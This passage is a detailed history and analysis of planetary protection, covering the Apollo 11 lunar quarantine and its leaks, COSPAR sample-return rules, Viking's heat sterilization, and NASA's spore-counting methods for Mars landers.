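The Lunar Receiving Laboratory had two conflicting aims: to protect the rocks from Earth's microbes and to keep any lunar microbes inside the building. Geologists wanted higher air pressure inside, so that air would flow away from the samples, while biologists wanted lower pressure, so that leaks would draw air inward. The biologists won, but the two groups kept arguing about how much rock the safety tests should use up.

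For those tests, technicians injected ground lunar rock into germ-free mice, quail and oysters, and exposed cockroaches, houseflies and shrimp to it, according to the website Silicon Canals. They also exposed plants. If nothing harmful appeared, the astronauts could leave 21 days after they first touched lunar dust. This was a reasonable screen for a fast-acting infection, but it could easily have missed a slow one, since some diseases, such as leprosy, take years to show symptoms.

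A rehearsal in October 1968 revealed 82 problems, including cracked, leaking gloves on the sealed cabinets where staff would handle the Moon rocks, CTV News reports. In December, an inspection team found about 140 deficiencies. During a full-scale simulation in March 1969, no laboratory completed its work without a break in containment.

John Hodge, who led the inspection, suggested testing the building with the microbe that causes Q fever, an illness that incapacitates people for days but seldom kills them. NASA's managers objected strongly, and the committee also advised against using a dangerous agent, because nobody wanted to risk making much of Houston ill. Their caution was understandable, but it meant that the laboratory's first test with live organisms of unknown behaviour would be the Apollo 11 quarantine itself. Nobody inspected the building again to confirm that NASA had made the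 changes the committee asked for. Instead, the heads of each test area signed certificates of readiness, the last less than 24 hours before Apollo 11 splashed down.

### Apollo 11's return, step by step

Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin came into contact with lunar dust as soon as they took off their helmets inside the lunar module. From then on, NASA treated the crew as possibly infected and tried to stop the dust from spreading. The two men brushed off their suits and vacuumed the lunar module. Before they rejoined Michael Collins in the command module, the crew kept its air pressure higher than the lunar module's, so that air would flow into the lunar module when the hatch opened. On the three-day trip home they vacuumed again, and the cabin air circulated through filters that NASA expected to trap particles the size of bacteria.

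Containment failed during the descent because the capsule was designed to vent air, IFLScience reports, and its vents had no biological filters. The committee had asked for filters, but Deke Slayton, who directed flight crew operations, said they would make the cabin dangerously hot and full of carbon dioxide within about ten minutes of splashdown.

The committee had also wanted the recovery ship to lift the capsule aboard unopened. NASA's recovery staff said the capsule was too heavy to hoist safely with men inside. So on 24 July, in the Pacific, swimmers handed the crew isolation garments and sprayed disinfectant around the hatch and vents. The astronauts climbed out into a raft, where the swimmers sprayed them with bleach, and a helicopter took them to the aircraft carrier USS *Hornet*.

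The garments had respirators rated to catch 99.98% of particles 0.3 microns across. The crew found salt water inside the garments, so they probably leaked. On the *Hornet*, the astronauts walked to a sealed trailer, and sailors then disinfected their path. The trailer went by ship, aircraft and truck to the Houston laboratory with the astronauts inside.

The committee was satisfied that nobody had broken containment during the recovery. That is true only if containment means following the agreed plan, since the plan itself let air and possibly dust out of the capsule. Wolf Vishniac, the Academy's representative on the committee, had argued that opening the capsule at sea made the rest of the quarantine pointless. His argument was largely right for an organism that could live in seawater, but the quarantine could still have slowed a disease that passed only between people.

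### Leaks in Houston

The laboratory had its own failures over the next two weeks. Aldrin had dropped a film magazine on the Moon, and a technician got lunar dust on his hand from it before he found Aldrin's note about it. Laboratory reports also describe a leaking sample bag, ruptured gloves and gas bubbling up through the drains. In August, according to Time's *Terrestrial Troubles*, a leak exposed four technicians to lunar material and brought the number of people in quarantine to 23, including six unplanned arrivals.

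Carter also counts six exposed staff, but Scoles, reporting on research by the environmental historian Dagomar Degroot, says 24 workers were exposed and had to enter quarantine. The larger figure is close to Time's total for everyone in quarantine, including the astronauts and the support staff who were scheduled to be there, so the figures may cover different groups.

The case against the quarantine holds whichever count is right. *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes* (Degroot, 2023) uses archives to show that NASA assured politicians and the public that its safeguards were impermeable, while federal officials privately agreed that the missions would release any lunar microbes that existed. The emergency plans also called for staff to break isolation for a fire or a medical crisis, so an astronaut who fell seriously ill with a lunar infection would have gone to a hospital.

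Degroot goes further and argues that the flawed protocol would have accelerated the release of microbes. This is more plausible if the alternative was a slower programme with a working laboratory than if it was no quarantine, since without quarantine the astronauts would have gone home to their families within days. He blames the hurry on NASA's fear that Soviet cosmonauts would reach the Moon first.

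### Why the quarantine ended

The laboratory found no dangerous organisms in the Apollo 11 samples, and the committee released the crew from quarantine on 11 August. It relaxed the rules for Apollo 12, whose crew wore ordinary flight suits and respirators instead of isolation garments, and it ended crew quarantine after Apollo 14 in 1971. By then scientists had tested rock from three landings and had good reason to think the Moon was lifeless. The only microbes that Apollo crews seemed to have brought back were bacteria from Earth, in a camera from the earlier lander Surveyor 3.

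The samples justified ending the quarantine, but they were not evidence that it had worked. With no microbes on the Moon, the crew would have escaped lunar disease however poor the containment was. Degroot concludes that the protocol "looked like a success only because it was not needed". The useful evidence was the torn gloves, the failed rehearsals and the salt water in the suits, and nearly all of it counted against NASA.

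Christopher Kraft, NASA's best-known flight director, complained that a few scientists "crying wolf" had made NASA spend millions on a stupid but politically unavoidable quarantine. He turned out to be right about the Moon, but NASA did not know that before it had samples, and collecting them created the risk.

### What restricted return means now

COSPAR now expects restricted Earth-return missions to "break the chain of contact", which means that anything exposed to unsterilized material from the other world must be sterilized or sealed in before it reaches Earth. Apollo 11 would have failed this standard when its hatch was opened after splashdown.

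The policy also protects the Moon, because COSPAR wants people to be able to travel freely between it and Earth. Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs* describes a proposal to put a biocontainment facility on the Moon, where the distance from Earth would help if something escaped. But COSPAR would expect samples to be as well contained on the way to the Moon as on the way to Earth, and a leak on the Moon could end unrestricted travel home for everyone there.

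Staff must test an unsterilized sample before releasing any of it, but COSPAR concedes that there may be no credible universal test for hazards, because nobody knows what a Martian organism would be like. It expects scientists to design better tests if they find such an organism. If they find something that replicates and did not come from Earth, the sample must stay contained unless they sterilize it.

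Mars is always in the restricted class. For small bodies and icy worlds, scientists decide case by case by asking whether most of the evidence indicates that:

1. the body never had liquid water;
2. it never had energy sources that living things could use;
3. it never had enough organic matter, or suitable carbon compounds and chemicals to react with them, to support life;
4. it became hotter than 160°C after its water disappeared;
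5. it has received enough radiation to sterilize life like Earth's;
6. equivalent material already reaches Earth naturally, for example in meteorites.

A sample needs containment only if the answer to all six questions is "no" or "uncertain", so a single "yes" exempts it. This makes sense when one condition would rule out life by itself, such as a body having always been dry. But COSPAR requires only a "preponderance" of evidence for a "yes", which in law usually means more likely than not. Taken literally, the rule would let scientists who were 60% sure that a comet had never held liquid water bring its dust home without containment, however uncertain they were about the other five answers. A review panel would probably ask for more confidence, but the wording does not require it.

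Mission planners have also discussed a much stricter limit for Mars samples, at most a one-in-a-million chance of releasing an unsterilized particle. COSPAR has not adopted this limit, and its guidelines for restricted return contain no release probability. A space agency could use the figure as a design target, but the policy does not require it.

The figure is easy to mistake for the chance of a disaster. The calculation has at least three factors:

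Chance of harm ≈ chance of release × chance that the particle carries a living organism × chance that the organism spreads and does damage

The limit applies only to the first, the one engineers control. If the other two were each 1 in 1,000, a mission that just met the limit would have a 1 in a trillion chance of causing harm. Those two values are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones before studying Martian rock.

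Even the release limit is very hard to verify. To be 95% confident from tests alone that a container fails less than once in a million uses, engineers would need about 3 million trials without a failure. They would instead have to combine estimates for each seal, weld and parachute, which works only for faults they have thought of. Such a calculation tends to leave out events like an astronaut dropping a film magazine and a technician later finding dust from it on his hand.

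### Mars samples in 2026

NASA and the European Space Agency had designed their joint campaign to return samples from Mars with containment in mind. In the plan CTV News described in 2023, a lander would collect the tubes filled by the Perseverance rover and launch them into orbit around Mars, where another spacecraft would seal them in a special container and bring them to Earth. The samples would then go to a dedicated laboratory. NASA hoped to have them by 2033.

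That design has since been cancelled. Isaacman wrote in August 2026 that this was the right decision because the design had too many contributors, its cost was rising past $11 billion and the samples would not have arrived until 2040 (Speroni, 2026, *Per Isaacman è stato giusto cancellare Mars Sample Return*). He still wants the samples, but at a lower cost. SpaceX and Rocket Lab have offered alternatives, though Speroni thinks both companies are concentrating on their rockets.

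The White House budget office tried to cancel the mission in two successive budgets, though some of the money was later restored, according to Cowing (2026) in *Possible News From The Committee on Astrobiology and Planetary Sciences Meeting*. In early October 2026, NASA had still not announced how it would fetch the tubes. Planning for the laboratory continued without a mission to supply it with samples, and the team defining its measurements published a final report in October 2025.

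China is therefore likely to be first. It plans to launch Tianwen-3 in late 2028 and bring samples back in 2031. To follow COSPAR's policy, China would need a sealed return system and a laboratory ready to hold and test the samples. NASA's Apollo laboratory was structurally complete 22 months before Apollo 11 returned, but staff were still correcting basic faults in the last weeks. To have even that margin, China would need a structurally complete laboratory by 2029.

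### The charge that caution is delaying discovery

In September 2025 the astrobiologist Chad Pozarycki, who had worked on NASA's sample analysis team for the Curiosity rover, argued in a SpaceNews essay that fear of Martian microbes was making sample return harder and more expensive than it needed to be. Scientists had recently reported possible signs of past life in a rock examined by the Perseverance rover. Laboratories on Earth could study such rock in far more detail than a rover can. Pozarycki also warned that China might claim the discovery while Perseverance's sample tubes stayed on Mars. Robitzski (2025) summarized the essay in *Planetary protection is keeping us from investigating Martian biosignatures*.

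Pozarycki's main complaint was about a double standard. He argued that planners do not hold crewed missions to Mars to the same level of protection as robotic ones because that would make them too difficult and expensive. COSPAR rejects this in principle, saying that planetary protection goals should not be relaxed for human crews and recommending quarantine for them. In practice, Pozarycki has a point. Controllers can order a robotic capsule with a broken seal to stay away from Earth, but they would hardly do that to a crew, and NASA opened the Apollo 11 capsule rather than endanger the people inside. The inconsistency could equally be a reason to relax the rules for robotic missions or to make the rules for crews stricter.

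Planetary protection also explains less of the delay than Pozarycki suggests. Containment surely added to the cost and complexity of the American mission, but Isaacman blamed the number of contributors and the programme's overall design. China faces the same COSPAR guidelines and is ahead. If it follows them and returns its samples in 2031, the rules cannot be what is stopping the United States.

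Research can continue during quarantine. COSPAR calls for prompt analysis inside containment, and staff can release sterilized pieces to other laboratories. NASA began sending out Apollo 11 samples on 12 September 1969, seven weeks after splashdown. Martian rock would probably take longer to clear, and sterilizing it might damage some of the organic molecules scientists most want to study. These are real drawbacks, but scientists can still make a delayed discovery later, while an escaped organism may be impossible to recapture. That argument supports containment but not indefinite delay, and it is strongest if agencies start building the laboratory early. Mueller admitted to Congress in 1966 that NASA should have recognized in 1961 that it needed its own laboratory.

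## Viking's heat sterilization and the move to categories, 1968 to 1994

When NASA ended the Apollo quarantine in 1971, it was already preparing a much stricter effort to keep Earth life off Mars. Its Viking programme launched two orbiters and two landers in 1975, and the landers carried instruments to look for living organisms. Martin Favero, who ran planetary quarantine work at the Center for Disease Control until 1972, gave two reasons for sterilizing the landers: to protect Mars and to keep the instruments from detecting microbes brought from Earth. The second reason gave Viking's own scientists a stake in the cleaning. According to NASA's history, the mission director, Tom Young, thought this overlap between scientific and quarantine requirements had probably helped.

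### Building a lander that could survive an oven

NASA chose dry heat to sterilize the Viking landers. Ethylene oxide, which it had used on its Ranger probes, was corrosive, could explode and did not reach microbes inside components. Radiation would have damaged the instruments, and steam was too destructive for electronics. Engineers could not fully isolate the life-detection instruments from the rest of the lander, so they had to bake the whole lander, according to the National Academies' *Additional Related Information*, an appendix to a 1992 report.

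Each lander had about 61,000 parts. From the mid-1960s the Jet Propulsion Laboratory oversaw heat tests on more than 40,000 parts of 262 types. Some solders turned brittle, capacitors could explode, and bolts worked loose because they expanded at a different rate from the metal around them. Engineers designed a new tape recorder with metal tape and dry lubricants. They chose nickel-cadmium batteries because lighter silver-zinc ones leaked after heating.

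Heat sterilization also limited the search for life. The biology team had to leave glucose, which most known organisms can feed on, out of its experiments because the heat would have broken it down. It also dropped an experiment to detect large organic molecules such as proteins, because that experiment needed an enzyme the heat would have destroyed.

Engineers had to deal with chemical contamination separately. They found hydrogen cyanide in the landing engines' exhaust and traced it to aniline left over from making the fuel. They removed the aniline by repeatedly freezing and thawing the fuel. In a test on soil like that expected on Mars, one engine dug a four-foot crater, far too large for a lander that had to sample undisturbed ground. Engineers replaced each engine's nozzle with 18 small ones, which reduced the disturbance at least 20-fold.

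### Counting, sealing and baking

Technicians assembled the landers in cleanrooms, wiped them down and took swabs at set stages to estimate how many spores remained. According to COSPAR, the programme chose spores as its indicator because they are hardy and resist dry heat. A full survey of a lander's surfaces needed 250 swabs, each normally covering four square inches. That came to about 0.65 square metres, so the spore total for the whole lander was an extrapolation. Nobody counted the microbes sealed inside components. To kill those, NASA relied on the heat tests that each component had to pass.

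The staff estimated that, after cleaning and before baking, each lander had fewer than 300 spores per square metre and fewer than 300,000 in total on its exposed surfaces, according to the National Academies' *Approaches to Bioburden Reduction for Lander Missions to Mars*. These figures later became the model for ordinary Mars landers.

Workers then sealed each lander in a bioshield, a cover of coated fibreglass cloth 0.13 millimetres thick, supported by aluminium tubes. They kept the pressure inside higher than outside so that air would leak outwards. During launch, excess gas escaped through a filter that kept microbes out. The bioshield stayed closed until the spacecraft was on its way to Mars.

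Staff at the Kennedy Space Center baked the landers in June 1975. They heated them from outside and also pumped hot nitrogen through the interior, because with outside heat alone the outer parts would have spent far too long at high temperature while the middle warmed up. They had to keep the lander at 111.7°C or more for 30 hours, starting when its coldest contaminated point reached that temperature. Including warming and cooling, one lander's treatment took more than 43 hours and the other's almost 50, and temperatures in the first reached 116°C. *On Mars*, a history of the planet's exploration, gives 40 hours and a maximum of 112°C, but those figures come from the mission plan.

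The sterilization temperature was a compromise, because baking at 104°C would have been gentler on the hardware than baking at 125°C but would have taken about ten times as long. The biology instrument received an extra 54 hours at 120°C before installation, because its team wanted less than a 1 in 1 million chance of contaminating its experiments.

### How sterile the landers were

Planners credited the final bake with reducing the number of spores by a factor of 10,000, which would leave fewer than 30 on each lander's exposed surfaces. They inferred the reduction from the known heat resistance of *Bacillus subtilis*, a spore-forming bacterium, and did not count survivors on the landers.

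Spores from real assembly rooms may have been harder to kill. Researchers simulated the Viking bake on spores collected from the air in such rooms, and some survived at every temperature tested, including after 30 hours at 135°C. The average reduction ranged from about 160-fold to 25,000-fold across temperatures from 105°C to 135°C.

"Sterilized" was therefore a loose description. An estimate of up to 30 surviving spores was too high to show that a lander met COSPAR's 1964 limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of a single organism aboard. Viking was well within the later limit on the chance of contaminating the planet. *New methodology for assessing the probability of contaminating Mars* calculates a chance of 6 in 1 million for each lander. By that figure, the combined chance for both landers was about 6% of the 2 in 10,000 that NASA allowed for the two Viking missions.

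On Mars, before the landers took in any soil, their biology instruments detected no contamination inside the instrument package. This was good for the search for life, but it could not show how many spores remained elsewhere on the landers.

### What sterilization cost

The National Academies appendix estimates that sterilization accounted for 5 to 15% of the mission's total cost. The Planetary Society's *The Cost of NASA's Viking missions* puts that total at $1.06 billion, so sterilization would have cost between $53 million and $159 million. Dirk Schulze-Makuch and Alberto Fairén, scientists who consider the present rules wasteful, put the share at more than 10% of $1 billion, according to Big Think's *How Sterile Do Mars Spacecraft Really Have To Be?*, which fits the upper part of the range.

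The wide range is unsurprising because it is hard to say which costs belong to sterilization. Viking would have needed a tape recorder anyway, so only part of the price of the heat-resistant one should count. The biology instrument cost $59 million and the gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer, which analysed organic compounds, cost $41 million, but these prices cover far more than heat-proofing. Before the launch, a U.S. House of Representatives hearing document attributed substantial cost increases to technical problems in critical lander subsystems, without singling out sterilization.

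Accounts also differ on whether the heat did any damage. According to the appendix, no instruments failed and sterilization caused no problems. NASA's history, however, describes problems with both organic-compound instruments. One developed a leak in its vacuum system during the final bake. Repairing it would have meant opening the bioshield and baking the lander again, which might have made NASA miss the launch window. There was no backup lander, because managers had cancelled it in 1974 to save about $9 million. The instrument's technical manager, Dale Rushneck, calculated that the leak would spoil only the most sensitive measurements, so NASA did not repair it. The other instrument worked on Mars but eventually failed after an electrical discharge. Rushneck suspected that heat had weakened its insulation, though nobody proved this.

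The appendix is therefore too generous, but the harm was small. NASA's engineers also believed the tougher parts made the landers more reliable, and one lander kept sending data until 1982. There was no unbaked lander to compare it with, so this is only weak evidence that sterilization helped.

### The falling odds of growth

Viking was also the first mission to test Martian soil for the conditions microbes need. Both landers found signs of strong oxidants, chemicals that break down organic matter, and neither detected organic compounds. Scientists concluded that no Earth organism could grow in the top few centimetres of soil between the polar caps.

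Deeper soil might have less of the oxidants, but it was also colder. Scientists estimated that the temperature four centimetres down in the northern hemisphere never rose above about −35°C. The lowest temperature at which they had confirmed growth on Earth was −15°C. COSPAR now uses −28°C as the lower limit for growth, including a safety margin, so the cold would still rule out growth there.

This was a broad conclusion to draw from two landers that had sampled a few square metres, no deeper than six centimetres and nowhere near the poles. Temperature maps from orbit supported extending the result to most of the planet, but the scientists accepted that they might have missed small warm spots.

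The estimated chance that a microbe released on Mars would grow had been falling even before Viking landed.

| Year | Source of the estimate | Chance of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | L. D. Jaffe, Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Almost certain |
| 1965 | Carl Sagan and Sidney Coleman | 1 in 100 |
| 1970 | Space Science Board study | 3 in 1 billion |
| Before the 1975 launches | NASA, for Viking | 1 in 1 million |
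| 1978 | Space Science Board committee, top 6 centimetres away from the poles | Below 1 in 10 billion |
| 1978 | Same committee, deeper soil away from the poles | Below 1 in 100 million |
| 1978 | Same committee, polar caps | Below 1 in 10 million |

NASA consulted the Board and chose a probability of growth for Viking that was about 300 times more cautious than the 1970 estimate. The National Academies' *History of Recommended Values for Probability of Growth* reports that estimates varied by a factor of 10 billion between 1964 and 1978.

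For a lander on surface soil, the 1978 estimate lowered the calculated risk by a factor of 10,000, the same reduction that planners had credited to baking. Suppose that all 300,000 spores on an unbaked lander reached the soil alive. With NASA's Viking figure, an average of 0.3 spores would start growing, and baking reduced that to 0.00003. The 1978 figure for surface soil gives 0.00003 without baking. At the polar caps, however, the 1978 figure gives an average of 0.03 for the same unbaked lander, which is 300 times the 1 in 10,000 that NASA allowed on average for each Viking mission.

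In 1978 the Board's committee therefore advised that the first exploratory missions to regions away from the poles did not need a final bake. It did not object to baking that added no cost and did not affect the scientific payload, but it did not want NASA to give up a useful experiment for unnecessary sterilization.

### Why the formula stopped guiding decisions

The growth estimate now largely determined how clean a lander had to be, and nobody could measure it. The committee had been reluctant to recommend any value. According to the National Academies' *Assessment of the 1978 Report*, a chapter of the same 1992 report, the committee's values were subjective and came to be debated.

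That chapter applied the formula, assuming that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 microbes would survive the journey and that between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 would get off the lander. With the 1978 value for surface soil, the risk of contaminating Mars was about 1 in 100 trillion for each microbe aboard. A lander could therefore carry 100 billion microbes and still have no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of contaminating the planet. On a spacecraft with a surface of 100 square metres, that is 100,000 microbes per square centimetre.

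Few biologists would have wanted to look for life with a spacecraft as dirty as the formula allowed. The formula covered only the risk that microbes would multiply, so as the estimated chance of growth fell towards zero, it required less and less cleaning. It left out dead cells, which can also interfere with an instrument's readings.

The formula had also stopped affecting missions to the outer planets. The 1978 growth values for Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune were so low that exploratory craft could meet the limit without any decontamination, and there was little reason to do the calculation for each craft.

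### The categories of 1984

After the 1978 report, NASA looked for simpler procedures that relied less on mathematical models. In 1983 three planetary protection specialists, DeVincenzi, Stabekis and Barengoltz, proposed basing each mission's requirements on its target and on what it would do there. NASA presented the scheme to COSPAR in 1984. COSPAR's life sciences body approved it, followed by its executive committee.

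The five categories were much like today's. The table that DeVincenzi and Stabekis published in 1984 lists only the Sun, Mercury and Pluto under Category I, which had no requirements, and gives the target bodies for the other categories as "to be determined". It still requires Category IV missions to analyze the probability of contamination, so COSPAR had reduced the role of probability without removing it.

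Categories made the rules more predictable. Under the old system, a mission's risk allowance could change, and a new estimate of the chance that microbes would grow at the destination could change the number a lander was allowed to carry by a factor of thousands. Once COSPAR had assigned a body to a category, engineers could work out most of a mission's requirements from its destination and whether it would land.

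The move to categories had a mixed effect on cost. A mission to a Category I body no longer needed any calculation, and other teams could plan around familiar methods such as cleanrooms. But a Mars lander had to be clean even if scientists thought microbial growth there was almost impossible. The earlier formula might eventually have let its builders avoid the expense of cleaning.

The formula made its users' reasoning easier to check than the categories did. An outsider could change one of Sagan and Coleman's assumptions and see how the limit moved. With categories, the main judgment was whether the chance of contamination was "remote" or "significant", and scientists could disagree about a mission without knowing whether they differed by a factor of two or a million. But the word "remote" was clearly not a measurement, while people could easily mistake "1 in 10 billion" for one, although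 the committee had arrived at it by judgment.

New evidence was easier to incorporate into the formula, because it changed one factor and therefore the result. With categories, a discovery changes the rules only if COSPAR decides that it justifies moving a body or adding a subcategory. The National Academies' *COSPAR Planetary Protection Policy* (2020) shows that Pluto, which needed no protection in 1984, was in Category II by 2017. In that version of the policy, COSPAR asked mission teams to consider whether Pluto might have liquid water beneath its surface. Such changes can take years, but under this system engineers don't have to redesign a spacecraft whenever an estimate changes.

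Categories were a better way to instruct engineers than a formula whose most important number was a guess. But scientists still had to judge how likely harm was when they assigned a mission to a category, and the formula had made the reasoning behind that judgment easier to see.

### The 1992 report and the end of routine baking

By the early 1990s the United States and the Soviet Union were planning new Mars landers, and NASA asked the National Research Council, the Academies' research arm, to review the rules. The Council's task group was assigned to advise only on landers that would not look for living organisms.

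The group drew on a 1991 NASA workshop about MESUR, a proposed series of small Mars landers. Participants thought the chance of growth was probably even lower than the 1978 committee had estimated. Liquid water was unlikely, and the right kind of microbe was unlikely to land in a place that suited it. They did not put the chance at zero, because small habitable spots might exist.

The task group agreed unanimously that the growth of Earth organisms on Mars was not a significant hazard. It was much more worried about false results from organic matter, including dead cells. Laboratory methods could now detect single cells, so contamination that Viking's instruments would have missed might mislead a later mission.

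The group's two main recommendations followed from this distinction. Landers that looked for living organisms should be sterilized at least as thoroughly as Viking. Other spacecraft should be at least as clean as Viking had been before its final bake, but did not need sterilization. The group also recommended abandoning attempts to calculate the probability of contamination.

The National Academies chapter calls estimates of growth "purely subjective" without better data, but it also relies on the conclusion that there is almost no chance of growth on present-day Mars. These positions are compatible, since scientists can have good reasons to think a chance is tiny without knowing whether it is 1 in a million or 1 in a trillion. There is still some tension between them, because the missing data was about small habitable spots, which were the main remaining concern. The 1992 recommendation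 applied to landers anywhere on Mars, whereas the 1978 committee had limited its advice to the first missions away from the poles.

The group acknowledged the main dangers of relaxing the rules. If habitable spots existed, microbes spread over a wide area would be more likely to reach one. Even without growth, an unsterilized lander would contaminate its surroundings, so the group warned that no later mission should look for life at the same site. A lander that found a promising site could therefore make it a poor choice for the mission best equipped to follow up. Lederberg's earlier point about local exceptions still applied.

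COSPAR adopted the distinction between the two kinds of lander in 1994. This fitted a pattern that Sterns and Tenen (2006) describe, in which COSPAR changed its rules largely on advice the Council's Space Studies Board prepared for NASA. Viking's evidence supported the change for most of the Martian surface, but was weaker for the poles and for unusually wet or warm places. COSPAR did not add separate rules for Special Regions until 2002.

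Landers built under the relaxed rules were still at least as clean as Viking had been before its bake. NASA's Mars Pathfinder, which launched in 1996 without instruments to detect life, carried about 29,000 spores, roughly a tenth of the limit for Viking before its bake. Its builders cleaned it with alcohol and baked some parts, but did not bake the assembled lander.

Engineers also found other ways to prepare a spacecraft that would look for life. The builders of the British lander Beagle 2, launched in 2003 with life-detection instruments, sterilized its parts separately with heat, radiation or gas plasma and then assembled them in an exceptionally clean room. NASA had little occasion to repeat the Viking treatment. Its *Planetary Protection is a “Wicked” Problem* (2017) notes that Viking was still the agency's only formally designated life-detection mission to another planet or moon.

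## Counting spores to limit a harm nobody has seen

After COSPAR's 1994 change, most teams sending landers to Mars had to show only that their spacecraft was as clean as Viking had been before it was baked. They did this by counting spores. The National Academies' *Summary of Procedures Currently Used to Assess Bioburden* noted in 2006 that scientists were discussing molecular methods, but that the requirements were still based on Viking-era culture techniques. COSPAR still uses such a culture test to define its Mars limits.

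### The standard test

NASA sets out the procedure in its technical standard for planetary protection. A technician rubs a damp cotton swab over no more than 25 square centimetres of the spacecraft, crossing the area in several directions. For larger areas, the technician uses a damp polyester wipe, which covers 0.1 to 1 square metre. Laboratory staff shake the swab or wipe in sterile liquid and put the container in an ultrasonic bath for two minutes to loosen the microbes.

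They then heat the liquid to 80°C for 15 minutes, which kills most actively growing cells but not spores. They cool it on ice, mix part of it with a nutrient jelly in dishes, and keep the dishes at 32°C for 72 hours. Then they count the colonies, treating each as the offspring of one spore. They also put unused swabs and wipes through the same steps to check whether any of the microbes came from the laboratory.

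NASA's planetary protection handbook recommends extra counts after 24 and 48 hours because colonies can grow over one another. In its illustration, a dish with 12 colonies shows only eight at 72 hours.

### The limits for Mars landers

COSPAR allows an ordinary Mars lander to carry up to 300,000 spores on its surfaces, with an average of no more than 300 per square metre. The limit for the whole craft, including spores between joined surfaces and inside materials, is 500,000.

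A lander that looks for living organisms or enters a Special Region may carry at most 30 spores on its surfaces. If it lands inside a Special Region, the limit applies to the whole lander. Otherwise, engineers can apply it to just the parts that handle samples or touch the Special Region, as long as those parts stay clean until they are needed. The limit matches the estimate for a Viking lander after it was baked.

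The surface limit of 300,000 spores applies to the whole spacecraft, so larger spacecraft have to be cleaner per square metre. At 1,500 square metres, the limit is equivalent to 200 spores per square metre. In *Office of Planetary Protection Update*, Benardini, Lalime and Spry (2026) told a National Academies committee that NASA's current requirements were not sufficient for robotic missions above that size.

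### From 15 colonies to 158,000 spores

Suppose engineers are preparing a rover with 200 square metres of exposed surface. They take 40 wipe samples of half a square metre each and find 15 colonies in all. They normally culture a quarter of the liquid from each wipe, so they multiply the count by four. They must also allow for spores that the wipe failed to pick up or release, and this example assumes that they recover 20% of the spores.

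The engineers also can't reach some of the rover's surfaces, or sample some of its materials without destroying them. For these, they use the highest spore densities in NASA's standard: 5,000 per square metre for enclosed surfaces from a cleanroom with biological controls, and 130 per cubic centimetre for nonmetallic materials such as plastics.

| Step | Calculation | Spores |
|---|---|---|
| Colonies counted | 40 wipes covering 20 m² | 15 |
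| Allow for liquid not cultured | 15 ÷ 0.25 | 60 |
| Allow for spores not recovered | 60 ÷ 0.2 | 300 |
| Average density | 300 ÷ 20 m² | 15 per m² |
| All exposed surfaces | 15 × 200 m² | 3,000 |
| Enclosed surfaces | 5,000 × 5 m² | 25,000 |
| Inside materials | 130 × 1,000 cm³ | 130,000 |
| Whole rover | 3,000 + 25,000 + 130,000 | 158,000 |

The rover passes easily, but less than 2% of its spore total comes from samples taken from it. The rest is calculated from assumed densities, which are meant to be cautious, and most of it is attributed to one litre of plastic. Engineers can lower that figure by testing or baking the plastic.

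The estimate also depends on what share of the spores the test recovers. When researchers put known numbers of spores on steel plates, the standard test recovered about 7% of them, while a faster microscope method recovered 38%. A 7% recovery rate would raise the estimate for the rover's exposed surfaces from 3,000 spores to about 8,600.

More than 85% of spacecraft samples typically produce no colonies, according to NASA's handbook, but the surfaces may still have spores on them. If all 40 wipes in the example had produced no colonies, the engineers could be 95% confident only that the exposed surfaces held fewer than about 600 spores. *Bayesian Framework for Bioburden Density Estimation in Planetary Protection* criticizes the usual calculation, which also dates from Viking, for treating error arbitrarily, but describes the result as a conservative upper bound. The handbook suggests that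 Bayesian statistics, which combine new counts with earlier information, may describe the uncertainty better.

The test is far too weak to confirm the limit of 30. If the imaginary rover had 30 spores on its exposed surfaces, about three would lie in the areas wiped, and losses in the laboratory would reduce the expected number of colonies to 0.15. The engineers would find no colonies about 86% of the time, and about 22% of the time even if the rover had 300 spores, ten times the limit. COSPAR therefore has teams count spores before the sterilizing treatment and then apply the reduction that the treatment is known to achieve. The final estimate depends heavily on this reduction factor, which was already uncertain for Viking.

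### Curiosity's drill bits

NASA's Curiosity rover, which launched in November 2011, met the numerical limits comfortably. Benardini and colleagues reported in 2014 that the whole spacecraft carried about 278,000 spores at launch, a little over half of what COSPAR allows. The exposed surfaces of the landed hardware had about 56,400, less than a fifth of the limit for those surfaces.

The mission nevertheless departed from its planetary protection plan. Engineers had sterilized the rover's drill bits and sealed them in a box, which the rover was supposed to open on Mars. They later worried that a rough landing might damage the mechanism for picking up a bit, leaving the drill useless, so they opened the box before launch and fitted one bit to the drill. Catharine Conley, then NASA's planetary protection officer, learned of the change only late in the preparations.

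NASA responded by moving Curiosity from the category for landers that may enter a Special Region to the one for ordinary landers, which must stay out. The engineers' worry about the drill was reasonable, and so was this way of limiting the risk, since a slightly dirtier bit matters less on dry ground. But NASA had changed where the rover could go to suit finished hardware. An officer who hears of a deviation shortly before launch has few other choices.

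The problem would not have shown up in the spore count, because a few spores on one drill bit hardly change a total of 278,000. But the bit goes straight into Martian rock. The plan protected it by controlling how people handled it, so compliance depended on those people telling the officer when they changed the procedure.

### What a spore count leaves out

The culture suits microbes that grow best with warmth, oxygen and plenty of food. Live microbes may produce no colonies if they cannot tolerate oxygen, grow only in the cold or make their own food from simple chemicals. Mars is cold and has hardly any oxygen, so some microbes that the test misses may be better suited to conditions there than those it detects.

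The heating step also kills most microbes that do not form spores. NASA's standard accounts for them by multiplying the spore figure by ten in its assumed surface densities, whatever species are present.

Counting spores is still a sensible way to check cleaning, because a procedure that removes such hardy cells has probably removed many weaker microbes too. The method has also changed so little that laboratories can compare a new lander with Viking. However, the count does not measure how many organisms could live on Mars.

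Staff need other tests to detect dead cells and organic traces. The handbook describes one quick test, borrowed from medical device manufacturing, that detects material from the cell walls of living, dead and unculturable bacteria. But that material comes from a group of bacteria with few spore-formers, so staff cannot easily convert the result into a spore count. NASA accepts the test for screening hardware before official sampling, but not for showing that a spacecraft meets the limits.

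Mission teams list all organic material present in amounts above one kilogram, giving each product's commercial name and estimated mass. The list doesn't show which molecules might escape, and suppliers often treat the manufacturing details that affect this as trade secrets. NASA also requires a list of biological material carried on purpose. This would include seeds for an experiment but not skin cells shed by technicians.

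Such traces matter because they can appear in a mission's results, as they did in Curiosity's. Daniel Glavin and colleagues reported in 2013 that vapour from a chemical the rover carried for its own experiments had leaked inside its main organic-chemistry instrument. Even a perfect spore count would not have warned of this leak. They recognized the contamination partly because they had run the instrument without soil.

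### What lives in the cleanrooms

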